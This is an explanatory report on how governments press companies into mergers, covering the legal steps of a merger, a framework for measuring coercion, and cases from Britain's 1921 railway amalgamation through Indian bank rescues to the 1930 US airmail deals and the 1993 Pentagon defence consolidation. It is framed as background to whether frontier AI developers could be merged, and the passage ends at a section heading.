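# How Governments Compel Companies to Merge, and Which Levers Reach Frontier AI Developers

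## How a merger is made and where a government can press

A merger combines two or more companies into one. In a market economy, companies normally decide for themselves whether to merge. The state sets the rules and, for large deals, checks that the merger will not harm competition or national security. When a government wants a merger that the companies do not, it seldom orders one outright. More often it threatens companies that refuse with the loss of a contract, loan or licence they depend on. A lever is a power or resource that a government can give, withhold or use to change what a company does. A compelled merger is one that at least one of the companies would not have made on those terms without government pressure.

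The main cases run from Britain's railways in 1921 to the US government's deals in 2025 and 2026. They bear on the newer question of whether a government could bring about a merger of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. No government is known to have forced two of these companies to merge, so any answer has to rest on how the levers worked in other industries and on what AI developers need from governments.

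A government may want a merger for several reasons. An industry may have more factories than it needs, and a merged company can close the costliest plants and run the others closer to capacity. Ministers may think domestic firms are too small to compete abroad. A background note in the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) names this belief in scale as a common reason for creating "national champions", large domestic companies that a government builds up or protects. A failing company may need a rescuer. A state may also want to keep a company from coming under foreign control, the motive that most interests Lenihan (2018) in *Non-Intervention and the “Internal” Intervention Alternative*. Priorities also change over time. Marcus Bokkerink, a former chair of Britain's competition authority, argues in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Industrial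 Policy* (2025) that economic resilience is rapidly replacing growth as the main aim of industrial strategy.

### Compelling, permitting, blocking and nationalising

Some government interventions in mergers resemble compulsion but do not force companies to merge. When a government permits a merger, it removes an obstacle, such as a competition rule, to a deal the companies already want. When it blocks a rival bid, it removes one buyer but leaves the target free to stay independent. Blocking can still affect the wider market. Dinc and Erel (2013), in *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied large merger attempts in the European Union from 1997 to 2006 and found that nationalist reactions by governments changed the outcomes of the bids they targeted and deterred foreign companies from bidding for other firms in the same country.

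A government can also nationalise companies and then merge them as their owner. In 1967 the British government acquired the fourteen largest domestic steel companies and combined them into the British Steel Corporation. The old owners could object to losing their companies, but once the state owned them, nobody outside it could refuse the merger.

Real cases mix these. In February 2006 the Italian energy company Enel said it was looking at opportunities in France, and the market expected a hostile bid for the French utility Suez. According to Lenihan, less than an hour after Enel's statement the managers of Suez and of the state-controlled gas supplier Gaz de France met the French prime minister and approved a friendly merger. Lenihan calls this "internal intervention," in which the state promotes a domestic merger to avoid fighting the foreign bid directly. Suez was probably not compelled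 in any strong sense, since its managers had their own reasons to prefer a friendly partner to a hostile one, and most of the pressure fell on Enel. Spain similarly backed a merger of Gas Natural and Endesa that year to keep Endesa from a foreign utility, but the attempt failed.

It is generally hard to tell whether a company would have merged without government pressure. No one can observe the alternative, and the people best placed to judge are rarely neutral. Directors facing a shareholder lawsuit have reason to stress the pressure on them, while ministers have reason to play it down.

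### From first talks to closing

The ordinary process is easiest to follow in the law of Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies.

A merger starts with private talks between chief executives or their bankers about the price, whether to pay in cash or shares, and who will run the combined business. A government has no formal role in these talks, but it may have prompted them. It can name a partner, promise support, or hint at what will happen if the companies stay apart. Five months before Enel's announcement, France's economy minister had asked Gaz de France and Suez to draft a merger plan.

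The merger then goes to each company's board, which manages the company or oversees its management under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section. The code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* section requires each board to pass a resolution that approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable. Shareholders cannot start this process without the directors, so a government that wants a merger has to get a handful of directors at each company to agree.

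Those people owe legal duties. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, describes a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their personal interests. If they do both, the "business judgment rule" keeps a court from second-guessing their decision, even if it turns out badly. This can help a government, because directors may lawfully count the loss of a public contract as a cost of refusing a merger. In 2008 a New York court applied the rule to the directors of the bank Bear Stearns, who had approved a federally assisted merger, in a judgment that FindLaw reproduces. The rule equally protects directors who study the threat and refuse, but not a director who agrees in order to keep a seat on the board. How far it covers deals with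 the state is unsettled. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a shareholder's claim of March 2026 that directors of the chipmaker Intel breached their duties.

Then the shareholders vote. They must have at least 20 days' notice, and the merger needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A government can vote any shares it owns, and a holder of most of the votes can usually also remove the directors. A board can secure much of the required vote in advance by selling shares to the buyer. Delaware Litigation's *Decisions on Bears Stearns Wachovia and Wells Fargo* (2008) notes that Bear Stearns sold its buyer 39.5% of the voting power. The deal then needed little more than a sixth of the remaining votes.

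However, the surviving company's shareholders generally get no vote if its charter and existing shares stay the same and any new shares it issues amount to no more than 20% of those already outstanding. In such a deal, a government pressing the buyer has to persuade only the buyer's board.

Competition authorities review the deal at the same time. In the United States, the companies in most large deals must notify the authorities and wait 30 days, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which shares the work with the Justice Department. The reviewing agency can let the deal through or demand more documents. A demand pauses the waiting period until the companies have substantially complied, and the agency then typically has another 30 days. After that it can drop the matter, negotiate conditions or ask a court to halt the merger. None of these powers can force two unwilling companies to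 merge, but a government can remove the obstacle that competition review poses to a merger. In many countries, the finance ministry may overrule the competition authority, according to the OECD note.

Banks, airlines, broadcasters and utilities usually also need approval from their own regulator, because a licence does not automatically pass to a new owner. A foreign buyer may also face investment screening, in which the government reviews company purchases on security or public-interest grounds and can block them or attach conditions. A government can withhold consent from a merger it dislikes, or threaten the licence of a company that would rather not merge.

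The buyer meanwhile has to raise the money. A government can lend it, guarantee someone else's loan, or discourage banks from lending to a competing bidder. The merger takes effect at closing, when the companies file their papers with the state. Delaware allows a merger agreement to let either board terminate the deal before then, even after the shareholders have approved it. Pressure on directors can therefore matter long after the announcement, when one side has found a problem in the other's accounts and wants to withdraw.

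### The levers

| Lever | What the government controls | Where it bears on a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The law itself | Any step, including the shareholder vote |
| Procurement | Public contracts | The boards' decision, through orders lost or gained |
| Conditional subsidies and loans | Public money on set terms | Financing, and survival without the merger |
| Licences and export permissions | The right to operate or sell abroad | Sector approval, and the ability to carry on alone |
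| Investment screening | Consent to certain purchases | The choice of buyer |
| State shareholdings | Votes, board seats or special vetoes | Election of directors and the shareholder vote |
| Antitrust waivers | Relief from competition rules | Competition review |
| Informal pressure on boards | Access to directors, and discretion over other matters | Talks, board approval and closing |

These levers differ in how much they can compel. An antitrust waiver can only help companies that are willing to merge, or that another lever has made willing. Investment screening can only rule out buyers. Procurement, credit and licences give a government more power to compel, because a company needs them whether or not it merges. The OECD note describes how governments can encourage companies to combine through control over credit, purchasing, taxes or subsidies. Its example is ICL, the British computer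 company formed from several domestic firms in 1968 with the help of government research subsidies.

State shareholding has recently become more prominent in the United States. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, points out that Washington preferred grants and tax incentives to ownership for decades. Its 9.9% stake in Intel departed from that practice. By June 2026, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) had counted $20.9 billion invested or committed since the start of 2025 in 16 transactions for direct stakes in companies. A minority stake gives its holder votes and a reason to contact the company, but not the power to dismiss the board.

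### Measuring the pressure

We can compare cases as different as a railway and a chipmaker by asking four questions about each. What did the company stand to lose by refusing? If it refused, what outside option did it have, such as finding another customer, lender, supplier or country? Did the government's demand have legal force? Did the merger happen in the form the government wanted, and did it last?

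The first two are inputs to coerciveness, which is how much worse off a company is if it refuses than if it had never been asked, given its alternatives. This comparison depends on the baseline, as does the distinction philosophers draw between threats and offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing, and an offer proposes to make them better off for agreeing. In *Coercion*, Kiener traces the modern debate to Robert Nozick, who in 1969 distinguished a baseline of what would normally happen from a baseline of what morality requires. This report uses what would normally happen. If a ministry has renewed a contract every five years and now makes renewal depend on a merger, that is a threat, even if the ministry has every right to buy elsewhere.

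Rescues are hard to classify. If a company will fail next week and the government offers it a loan on condition that it merges, refusing leaves the company where it would have been without the offer. Coerciveness is therefore zero, although the directors may well feel that they have no choice. Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could coerce when the only alternative was unacceptable. David Zimmerman also required that whoever makes the offer be keeping the other person from something better. Zimmerman's test is more useful for governments, since a state sometimes does shut out other lenders or buyers. If the company had good reason to expect a loan without conditions, the baseline is higher and the condition becomes a threat.

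Suppose a merger would cost a firm's owners $80 million because the price undervalues their shares. If the government threatens to end a contract worth $50 million to the firm, the firm refuses to merge, because losing the contract would cost less than merging. If the government also threatens to recall a loan that would cost the firm $40 million to replace, refusing would cost $90 million in total, so the firm agrees to merge.

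Small changes reverse the result. If a foreign customer would make good $15 million of the lost contract, refusal costs $75 million and the firm holds out. If the directors suspect a bluff, and think the government will carry out both threats with probability *p* and otherwise neither, they should accept only if 90*p* is greater than 80, which means *p* must be above about 89%. A sweetener of $35 million towards the merger cuts the owners' loss to $45 million, so the $50 million contract threat is enough without the loan threat. The coerciveness is then only $50 million, less than the $75 million that the firm with the foreign customer withstood. So the fact that a merger went through is, on its own, poor evidence that the pressure was heavy.

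The example simplifies by treating the firm as one decision-maker. Individual directors may fear for their own positions, a concern that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The other company must also agree, based on its own gains and losses.

A government that has no legal authority to order a merger can still make refusal costly. In many compelled mergers, a ministry cannot order the merger but has full authority over the contract it threatens to end. *The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016) argues that the US government used negotiated deals in the 2008 financial crisis partly because they offered a barely legal way around the ordinary requirements of public notice and comment, compensation for property taken, and shareholder rights. Few outsiders can challenge such a deal in court, and competitors with grounds to sue may prefer to seek a deal of their own. The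 paper also cites a 1976 ruling that a contractor may get relief if the government's conduct was "designedly oppressive", but a company that needs future contracts may be slow to sue.

The last question, about form and duration, matters because companies under pressure can make concessions and still avoid a full merger. They can offer a joint venture, sell one division, or agree in principle and then prolong negotiations until the minister is replaced. Even with firm government support, Gaz de France and Suez needed more than two years to complete their merger.

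## Mergers ordered by statute: Britain's railways in 1921

Britain's Railways Act 1921 is the clearest example of a government ordering companies to merge. The state had controlled most of the country's railways since the start of the First World War, which persuaded many people that the network would run better under fewer owners. State control ended on 15 August 1921, and the Act became law four days later. The purpose stated in UK Parliament's *Railways Act, 1921* (1921) was the "more efficient and economical working of the railway system".

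### Constituent and subsidiary companies

In a schedule to the Act, the UK Parliament listed every company that had to merge and assigned each to one of four groups: a Southern group, a Western group, and two larger groups that ran up the west and east sides of the country into Scotland. The list has 120 bodies, a few of which were joint committees rather than ordinary companies.

Of these, 27 were "constituent companies", mostly the big railways, which had to amalgamate with the others in their group to form a new company. The other 93 were "subsidiary companies", which the new company would then absorb. "Subsidiary" here mostly meant that the railway was small, like the Lee-on-the-Solent or the Mid-Suffolk Light Railway. It did not mean that another company already owned it.

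A company's classification as constituent or subsidiary affected its bargaining position. The constituent companies of a group wrote the amalgamation scheme together, and each had to agree to it. They also drew up the offers to the subsidiaries, which could accept or wait for a tribunal to decide. An amalgamation scheme had to follow the Act's rules on who would direct the new company, but an absorption scheme did not, so a subsidiary had no guaranteed say in who sat on the board. Either kind of scheme could compensate directors who lost their posts, if the shareholders consented, which gave directors less personal reason to resist.

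### The deadline and the tribunal

The constituent companies had until 1 January 1923, a little over sixteen months, to send the Minister of Transport an agreed scheme. They first had to submit it to their shareholders and to the holders of their debenture stock (long-term secured debt), using Parliament's procedure for private railway bills. The minister then passed the scheme to the Railways Amalgamation Tribunal, whose three members were named in the Act. The tribunal had to confirm the scheme unless it broke the Act's requirements or the companies had skipped a step.

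If a group missed the deadline, the tribunal wrote the scheme itself. The duty to consult shareholders applied only to agreed schemes, so shareholders could block a negotiated deal but not the merger. A scheme that the tribunal had confirmed or written bound everyone as if Parliament had enacted it. A company that refused to agree would still lose its independence, along with its part in writing the terms.

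Objectors got a hearing and could take questions of law to the Court of Appeal or, in Scotland, the Court of Session. The merged companies had to repay the tribunal's costs, including up to £35,000 in pay for its members and staff.

Two constituent companies could merge early under a preliminary scheme, and the new company then took their place in the talks for the whole group. The London and North Western and the Lancashire and Yorkshire railways did this at the start of 1922.

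### What shareholders received

Shareholders exchanged their old securities for securities in the merged company. When the tribunal set the terms, it had to consider what each company earned on its own and what it was worth as part of the group. But it had to ignore any increase in value that came solely from the mergers the Act required.

That exclusion weakened the incentive to hold out. Suppose a large railway earns £900,000 a year, its small neighbour earns £100,000, and merging them would save £100,000. In a free negotiation, the small company could demand most of the saving, because the merger could not happen without its agreement. If a tribunal instead divides the new shares in proportion to the companies' separate earnings, the small company's shareholders get a tenth of them. Their income rises to £110,000 if the merger achieves the saving, and they cannot raise it further by refusing.

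The Act also settled what the state owed the companies for wartime control. The companies received £60 million in two equal instalments, due at the end of 1921 and the end of 1922, and gave up all other claims for compensation for the state's possession of their lines. The government still had to honour its earlier agreements to make up shortfalls in their net receipts and to cover certain repairs. Of the £60 million, £24.5 million went to companies in proportion to their net receipts in 1913, and £25 million to those that had fallen behind on maintenance. The Act set aside £10 million for companies whose wage bills had risen unusually fast under standardised pay, and £0.5 million for possible claims by companies that owned lines but neither ran nor maintained them.

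Parliament put the money and the mergers in the same Act, so a company that opposed the bill was also opposing a settlement of its own claims. The money was not a payment for consent, however, because no company had to agree to a merger to get its share.

### What resistance achieved

Companies resisted most effectively before the Act passed. The government's 1920 proposals included a separate Scottish group. The Scottish companies argued that it would be too poor to pay the new national wage rates, and Parliament joined their lines to the two large English groups instead.

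Once the Act had passed, companies had less to gain by resisting. The Caledonian Railway and the North Staffordshire Railway joined their group's new company, the London Midland and Scottish, on 1 July 1923, six months after most of the others. It is unclear whether the delay got their shareholders a better price, because the terms they would have accepted earlier are unknown. The Great Western got the most favourable treatment. It alone kept its legal existence, and shareholders of the other six constituent companies in its group received Great Western stock. This may have been due more to its size than to any resistance, since it was far larger than the rest of the group.

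A railway also could not escape the law by moving its track to another country or by finding a new customer or lender. The four merged companies lasted 25 years, until the government nationalised them at the start of 1948.

### A plan without compulsion: the US Transportation Act 1920

The US Congress had faced a similar choice eighteen months earlier, when it returned the railroads to their owners after wartime federal control. Its *Transportation Act* (1920) directed the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, to prepare a plan for consolidating the railroads into "a limited number of systems". The Act did not list the systems, and its only deadline was "as soon as practicable". The ICC also had to preserve competition as fully as possible and keep existing trade routes where it could.

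No railroad had to follow the plan. Chest of Books' *Railroad Regulation*, taken from an old economics textbook, describes the plan as recommended to the railroads, not enforced. The ICC could authorise consolidations that fitted the plan, so the Act offered permission, much like an antitrust waiver.

The profitable railroads mostly did not want to merge. The idea was to combine strong lines with weak ones, and the strong lines objected to taking over railroads that would cost them money to maintain, as John Ferrell explains in an essay for the Coolidge Foundation. President Calvin Coolidge repeatedly urged Congress to promote consolidation, and in 1925 he told an Indiana senator that he supported making it compulsory, but Congress never did so.

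The ICC was reluctant too, and did not adopt a final plan until December 1929, almost ten years after the Act. *ICC Proposed Railroad Consolidation Plan* quotes the view in the 1932 edition of Moody's, an investors' manual, that the commission had acted "almost against its better judgment". Full consolidations had to fit a plan that did not yet exist, so the delay held back even willing railroads. Some instead bought control of other lines and assembled systems of their own choosing, as Time's *Eastern R. R. Consolidation* described in the eastern states. Congress dropped the requirement for a plan in 1940.

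### Compulsion that had to pass a test: the Coal Mines Act 1930

British coal was far more fragmented than the railways had been. In 1931 the coal mines still had about 1,500 separate owners, according to a speech in Parliament (Hansard, *Mines Department of the Board of Trade*). The speaker complained that every inquiry into the industry had recommended mergers.

The first attempt at compulsion, an Act of 1926, relied on the owners to start the process. One owner or a few could propose a merger that their neighbours opposed. It would take effect if the Railway and Canal Commission, a specialist court, found it in the public interest and fair to the parties, as a speaker explained in Hansard (1930). By the end of 1929 the court had confirmed seven schemes, including voluntary ones, according to Hansard's *Amalgamation schemes* (1930).

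The Coal Mines Act 1930 therefore created a Coal Mines Reorganisation Commission, chaired by Sir Ernest Gowers, which could draft merger schemes where the owners had not. But it had to show the Railway and Canal Commission that each merger would serve the national interest, lower the cost of producing or selling coal, and not financially harm any of the businesses involved.

The last condition was especially hard to meet. The mergers were meant to concentrate production in the best pits, and the owner of a good pit could plausibly argue that sharing a company with bad ones would injure the business. The court also had to rely on forecasts, which an unwilling owner could dispute at length. The railway tribunal did not face this problem, because Parliament had already decided that the mergers would happen and had left the tribunal to settle the terms.

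Results were poor from the start. In December 1931 the government reported only one completed amalgamation and two awaiting the court, and an MP asked in Hansard (1931) whether that was "a very poor result". Early in 1933 Gowers warned owners at Cardiff that they would have to merge, voluntarily or by compulsion. The Spectator's *Coal Combines* (1933) noted that years had passed before his commission notified even two districts, Fife and Cannock Chase, that they must prepare schemes. That June the minister confirmed in Hansard (1933) that no compulsory scheme had taken effect.

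The threat lost much of its force because nobody carried it out for three years. In February 1936 the government conceded that the Act as worded did not contain the compulsory powers Parliament had meant to give (Hansard, 1936). It promised a bill to correct this, but withdrew it after strong opposition.

### A standing power: section 45 and Lakshmi Vilas Bank

Parliament wrote the 1921 Act for a single reorganisation, but Section 45 of India's Banking Regulation Act gives the authorities a permanent power to merge one bank into another. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, can prepare a merger scheme if it considers this necessary for the public, for depositors or for the proper management of the bank. The central government then decides whether to approve it.

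In November 2020 the authorities used this power on Lakshmi Vilas Bank, a struggling private lender. The government imposed a moratorium that restricted withdrawals, and the Reserve Bank replaced the board with an administrator (TaxTMI's summary of the scheme). On 17 November the Reserve Bank published a draft scheme to merge the bank into DBS Bank India, the local arm of a large Singapore bank. *LVB shareholders to ask RBI to reconsider stand on merger with DBS* (Karthik and Mohan) reported that shareholders and others had until 20 November to comment. The government published the final scheme on 25 November, according to the bank's stock exchange filing (Lakshmi Vilas Bank, 2020). The next day the Bombay High Court refused to halt the merger (Outlook Business, *Bombay HC Refuses To Stay Merger Of Lakshmi Vilas Bank, DBS*). The merger took effect on 27 November, ten days after the draft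 appeared.

DBS was a willing buyer, so only Lakshmi Vilas and its investors were forced into the merger. The shareholders had no vote, as in the bank merger Switzerland arranged by emergency ordinance in 2023. They also received nothing, because the scheme reduced Lakshmi Vilas's share capital to zero. Holders of its Tier-II bonds, debt meant to absorb losses before depositors do, lost their investment as well.

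Whether this was harsh depends on what the shares were worth. If the bank was insolvent, the shareholders lost nothing they would otherwise have kept, but if it still had value, they were forced to give that value to DBS for free. No tribunal settled the question beforehand, so the investors went to court.

### The litigation since 2020

The Madras High Court also declined to stop the merger, but it was uneasy about cutting the shares to zero. The judges said this required "very, very compelling reasons", according to Bar and Bench's *Madras High Court grants Lakshmi Vilas Bank shareholders limited interim relief*. The court told DBS Bank India to set money aside in case the shareholders later won compensation, Business Standard's *Madras HC tells DBS Bank to create reserve fund for LVB shareholders* reported.

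In 2022 the Supreme Court let minority shareholders move the cases about the merger to the Madras High Court. In April 2024 the High Court left the merger in place but gave the Reserve Bank four months to reconsider the bond write-off in light of shareholders' and bondholders' losses, according to LatestLaws' *Madras HC refuses to interfere with LVB DBS merger*. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 24 July 2024, noting that the merger involved a foreign bank and that stalling it would have wider effects, according to The Week's *SC stays Madras HC order asking RBI to evaluate assets of LVB* (2024). This is the latest known ruling, so the investors still have no valuation or payment.

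In 2023 India's Supreme Court freed DBS from criminal liability for the conduct of Lakshmi Vilas, the bank it had absorbed, according to SCC Online's *RBI's Amalgamation Scheme aimed at securing larger public interest* (2023). But the auditors qualified their opinion in DBS Bank India's *Annual report FY 2024-25* because of a pending Delhi case about deposits of roughly ₹7.9 billion that Lakshmi Vilas had set against loans.

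Two judgments from 2026 on other banks suggest how far Indian courts will intervene. Indian Cooperative's *HC disposes PMC merger Petitions, declines to interfere with RBI Scheme* reported that in March the Bombay High Court declined to undo the merger of Punjab and Maharashtra Co-operative Bank into Unity Small Finance Bank, despite complaints about payouts spread over up to ten years. The court would step in only if a scheme was arbitrary, irrational or based on irrelevant considerations, according to SCC Online's *Bombay HC affirms RBI’s revival plan of Punjab and Maharashtra Co-operative Bank*.

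The Supreme Court was stricter in October, in a case about Yes Bank, which the authorities had restructured under section 45 in March 2020 without a merger. The final scheme omitted a draft provision that allowed the bank to write down about ₹84 billion of bonds, but the bank's administrator wrote them down the next day. Justice Dipankar Datta (2026), in *Yes Bank Limited vs Axis Trustee Services Limited*, considered whether the administrator could do this without a specific provision in the scheme, and the court ruled that the administrator could not, as Thyagarajan reported in *Supreme Court upholds quashing of Yes Bank's ₹8,415 crore AT1 bond write-off*. Yes Bank and the Reserve Bank have asked the court to review the decision, according to Bar and Bench's *Yes Bank, RBI seek review of Supreme Court verdict*.

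The ruling might help the Lakshmi Vilas bondholders, but they held a different type of bond. Their bonds were also written off before the merger took effect, according to ThePrint's *DBS Group faces lawsuit after Lakshmi Vilas Bank takeover*, whereas Yes Bank's were written off after its final scheme was in force.

### What a statute needs to work

The most important element is making the merger the default outcome. In 1921 and 2020, the merger went ahead if the companies did nothing. In the American and coal cases, companies that did nothing stayed independent, so reluctant ones could avoid merging by waiting.

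Naming the companies that will merge makes the default usable. Parliament decided which railways would merge before they began to negotiate, and the Reserve Bank named a specific buyer. The ICC, however, spent almost a decade deciding which railroads to group together, and Gowers had to find workable combinations among some 1,500 owners. Naming the companies also means the political fight comes before any merger talks begin, and a government needs enough votes to win it. Coolidge never got Congress to make consolidation compulsory.

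A tribunal helps if its task is to set the terms of a merger. The coal industry also had a tribunal, but that one had to decide whether each merger should happen, which gave every unwilling owner a chance to stop it.

Compensation is the element a government can most easily leave out. The Lakshmi Vilas merger went through on schedule although the bank's shareholders got nothing. But the 1921 Act provided a valuation rule and a body to apply it before the railways merged. In India, the dispute over the bank's value began in earnest only after the merger and has continued for years.

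## Government contracts: US airlines in 1930 and defence companies in the 1990s

A government that buys most of what an industry sells can push companies to merge without a law that names them. In 1930, US airlines depended on government mail contracts, and the Post Office chose which airlines should combine and steered contracts to them. In the 1990s, the Pentagon, the main buyer of US weapons, warned defence companies that it would buy less and left them to find their own merger partners.

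### The airlines' dependence on mail

American airlines began in the mid-1920s as mail carriers. Their founders wanted Post Office contracts, which indirectly subsidised flying, according to van der Linden's *Airlines and Air Mail* (2002). In 1931 mail still brought in about 85% of the industry's revenue and passengers about 15%.

Walter Folger Brown, postmaster general under President Herbert Hoover, told Congress that every passenger line in the country had lost money in 1929. Early in 1930 the Aviation Corporation, the parent of American Airways, discovered that its Ford Tri-Motor airliners cost $2.09 a mile to fly, not $1.33 as it had believed. A committee of its directors recommended closing every passenger line except one experimental line unless Congress changed how the Post Office paid airlines to carry mail.

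Until 1930 the Post Office paid airlines by the weight of the mail they carried. A contractor had to fly on schedule however little mail it had, and it could raise its income by stuffing the mailbags. The Air Mail Act of 1930 (the McNary-Watres Act) paid instead for space on the aircraft, whether or not mail filled it. It capped payment at $1.25 a mile, or 40 cents a mile for loads of up to 225 pounds. Brown's first scale for heavier routes started at 40 cents a mile and added bonuses, including 13 cents a mile for an aircraft with several engines and up to 7.5 cents a mile for one that carried passengers. An airline with larger aircraft therefore earned more from the mail and could sell the spare room as seats.

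The Act also gave Brown considerable power over individual companies. An airline that had carried mail for two years could exchange its contract for a certificate lasting up to ten years from the contract's start, but Brown could then revise its pay. He could also extend or consolidate routes when he thought this was in the public interest. He had wanted to negotiate new contracts without bids, but Clyde Kelly, a congressman from his own party, thought this gave one man too much power and had it removed from the bill.

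### The meetings of 1930

On 19 May 1930, less than three weeks after Hoover signed the Act, Brown met representatives of the larger airlines in a room next to his office. Critics later called the meetings secret, although the Post Office had issued a press release about the first one. Attendance was by invitation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airmail Comes of Age* says Brown deliberately left out many smaller airlines.

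Brown wanted three competing coast-to-coast routes, each run by one well-financed company. United Aircraft and Transport already controlled the northern route because it had bought National Air Transport that spring. Brown asked the airlines to agree among themselves who should fly the other two. He planned to award the mail without bidding, as "extensions" of contracts they already held.

By early June the airlines had agreed on seven of the twelve routes under discussion, but on neither of the new transcontinental ones. They asked Brown to arbitrate and promised to accept his decision. But John McCarl, the comptroller general, had to approve federal payments. In July he ruled that an extension could only be a minor addition to an existing route, so Brown would have to invite bids after all.

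He did so on terms that few airlines could meet. Bidders had to post a bond of $250,000, when $11,000 to $16,000 was usual for a mail route. They also needed six months' experience of flying at night on a route of at least 250 miles, which the Act did not require. But two companies could bid jointly and only one of them needed the experience, so a small airline could take part by bidding with a large one.

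This is roughly what happened on the southern route. Delta Air Service, which flew passengers between Birmingham and Dallas, had a fair claim to part of it. Brown suggested that the Aviation Corporation buy Delta, which reluctantly sold a 55% stake for $143,000 and gave up its regular passenger service. Erle Halliburton, who owned Southwest Air Fast Express, threatened to go to court to cancel the extensions and certificates Brown had granted. The Aviation Corporation agreed to pay $1.4 million for his half of a joint company if it won the contract. The two submitted the only bid, at the maximum rate.

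Halliburton probably got such a good price because he could threaten to sue. Brown's plan relied on a generous reading of the Act, and a lawsuit might have stopped it. Delta could not make a comparable threat.

### How Western Air Express came to merge

Two airlines had strong claims to the central route, from New York to Los Angeles. Transcontinental Air Transport (TAT) flew passengers over most of it but put them on a train between New York and Columbus, Ohio. TAT had no mail contract and was losing a lot of money. Western Air Express, based in Los Angeles, flew as far east as Kansas City and had grown rich on a well-paid mail contract elsewhere. The head of TAT had proposed combining the two airlines in 1928, but Western had turned him down.

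Brown wanted a single operator and pressed TAT and Western to combine. TAT was willing because a mail contract was its best hope of survival, but Western was reluctant. Two days after the first meeting, a colleague telegraphed Western's president, Harris Hanshue, that the company's backers would not surrender control and "would rather stay independent". This is unusually good evidence that the merger was compelled, because it comes from private messages sent during the talks rather than from a lawsuit years later.

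Hanshue also protested to Brown, because the airlines' committee had proposed to leave his company, Western, undisturbed on only 340 of its 3,900 miles of passenger routes. He argued that Western had earned the right to carry mail on all of them.

Western could have refused and stayed in business, keeping its old mail business, and it had enough night-flying experience to bid for the central route alone. But Brown would decide which bidder was "responsible", and van der Linden describes an unwritten promise that the joint company would win. Western would then have been flying passengers at a loss against a rival with a mail contract, and Brown could have cut Western's pay for the mail it still carried. EBSCO's *Air mail route scandal* gives a blunter account, in which airlines that objected faced losing mail contracts altogether. Even van der Linden, who mostly defends Brown as a regulator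 building a stable industry, writes of Brown's "ultimate coercive power".

Brown's pressure on Western was a threat when compared with what Western could have done without his intervention, which was to compete for the whole central route with a fair chance of winning. Brown could say that he was offering Western half of something new, because it had no mail contract on that route to lose.

After six weeks of hard bargaining Hanshue gave in, and on 15 July 1930 TAT and Western formed a new company, Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA), into which each put part of its business. Western's backers had insisted on control, but Western held 237,500 shares, the same number as TAT, which was going broke. A Pittsburgh aviation company joined in August and received 25,000 shares.

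Western also had to leave the southern route to American Airways and sell its property there. It believed it had invested at least $1 million, but an audit had valued the property at $290,000, and Brown set the price at $400,000. The Post Office made Western buy 20,000 of its own shares from the Aviation Corporation at $55 each, which was $35 above the market price and added up to a premium of about $700,000.

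TWA still had to win the auction, and it asked for 97.5% of the maximum rate. United Avigation, which three small airlines had set up a week before the bids were due, asked for 64%. The Post Office rejected the cheaper bid, and McCarl demanded an explanation. He ruled that the night-flying condition was illegal, but in January 1931 he accepted that United Avigation was not a responsible bidder, since its funding depended on winning the contract. By then TWA had been flying the route for more than two months. Airlines under three holding companies ended up with 24 of the 27 airmail contracts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*.

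### The reversal of 1934

Brown left office with Hoover in March 1933. That year the Senate set up a committee, chaired by Hugo Black, to investigate mail contracts. Black was an Alabama Democrat who distrusted big business, and the small airlines gave him much of his material. The committee's hearings on airmail opened in January 1934 and made the 1930 meetings notorious as the "spoils conferences".

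Paul Henderson, a vice president of United, confirmed to the committee that Brown had added thousands of miles of routes without competitive bids. Henderson thought this was legal, and van der Linden agrees, pointing out that Congress had provided no money for new contracts. William MacCracken, the lawyer who had chaired the airlines' committee in 1930, declined to hand over documents. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the inquiry, Brown and MacCracken both held stock in companies that benefited from the awards.

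In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled all the domestic airmail contracts and gave the job to the Army, which began flying the mail on 19 February. Its pilots had little preparation, its aircraft were unsuitable, and the weather was terrible. The Army had 66 major accidents in about three months. Thirteen airmen died, five of them on flights carrying mail.

Roosevelt had to return the mail to private airlines. A new Air Mail Act that June broke up the aviation holding companies and barred airlines from owning any interest in aircraft manufacturers. But the airlines Brown had favoured continued to dominate the industry for more than four decades, van der Linden writes. TWA kept flying long after it lost the contract that had led to its creation.

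The Army's failure showed a weakness in this lever. The airlines could not do without the Post Office, but it had no other safe way to move mail by air. A customer can credibly threaten to stop buying from one supplier if others are ready to take over, but it is much harder to do this with all of them at once.

### The Pentagon dinner of 1993

Sixty years later the government was again the main customer of an industry that it thought had too many companies. The Cold War had ended and military budgets were shrinking. By the late 1990s the money Congress provided for new weapons, adjusted for inflation, had fallen to well under half its mid-1980s peak.

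In 1993 senior officials invited the heads of the big defence companies to a dinner at the Pentagon that became known as the "Last Supper". William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, told them that falling procurement budgets could no longer support so many major contractors, and the officials encouraged the companies to consolidate (Frost 2026, *Rethinking the American Military-Industrial Architecture*).

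Mergers followed quickly. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995. Boeing bought Rockwell's aerospace and defence businesses in 1996 and merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Raytheon took over the defence businesses of Texas Instruments and Hughes that same year.

Executives had to take the warning seriously because the Pentagon is often the only customer for a product (Department of Defense, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, 2022). Bombers, for example, have no private buyers, and foreign governments can buy them only with Washington's permission. Major programmes are also rare and take years, so a company that loses one competition may be unable to keep its designers and factories until the next. The lower demand that the Pentagon forecast would result from its own decisions and those of Congress.

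The main alternative was to leave the business. General Electric sold its aerospace division to Martin Marietta, and General Dynamics sold its missile operations to Hughes. A company with other profitable divisions could do this fairly comfortably, but one that made little besides weapons had to buy competitors, sell itself or shrink.

### Paying for mergers through contracts

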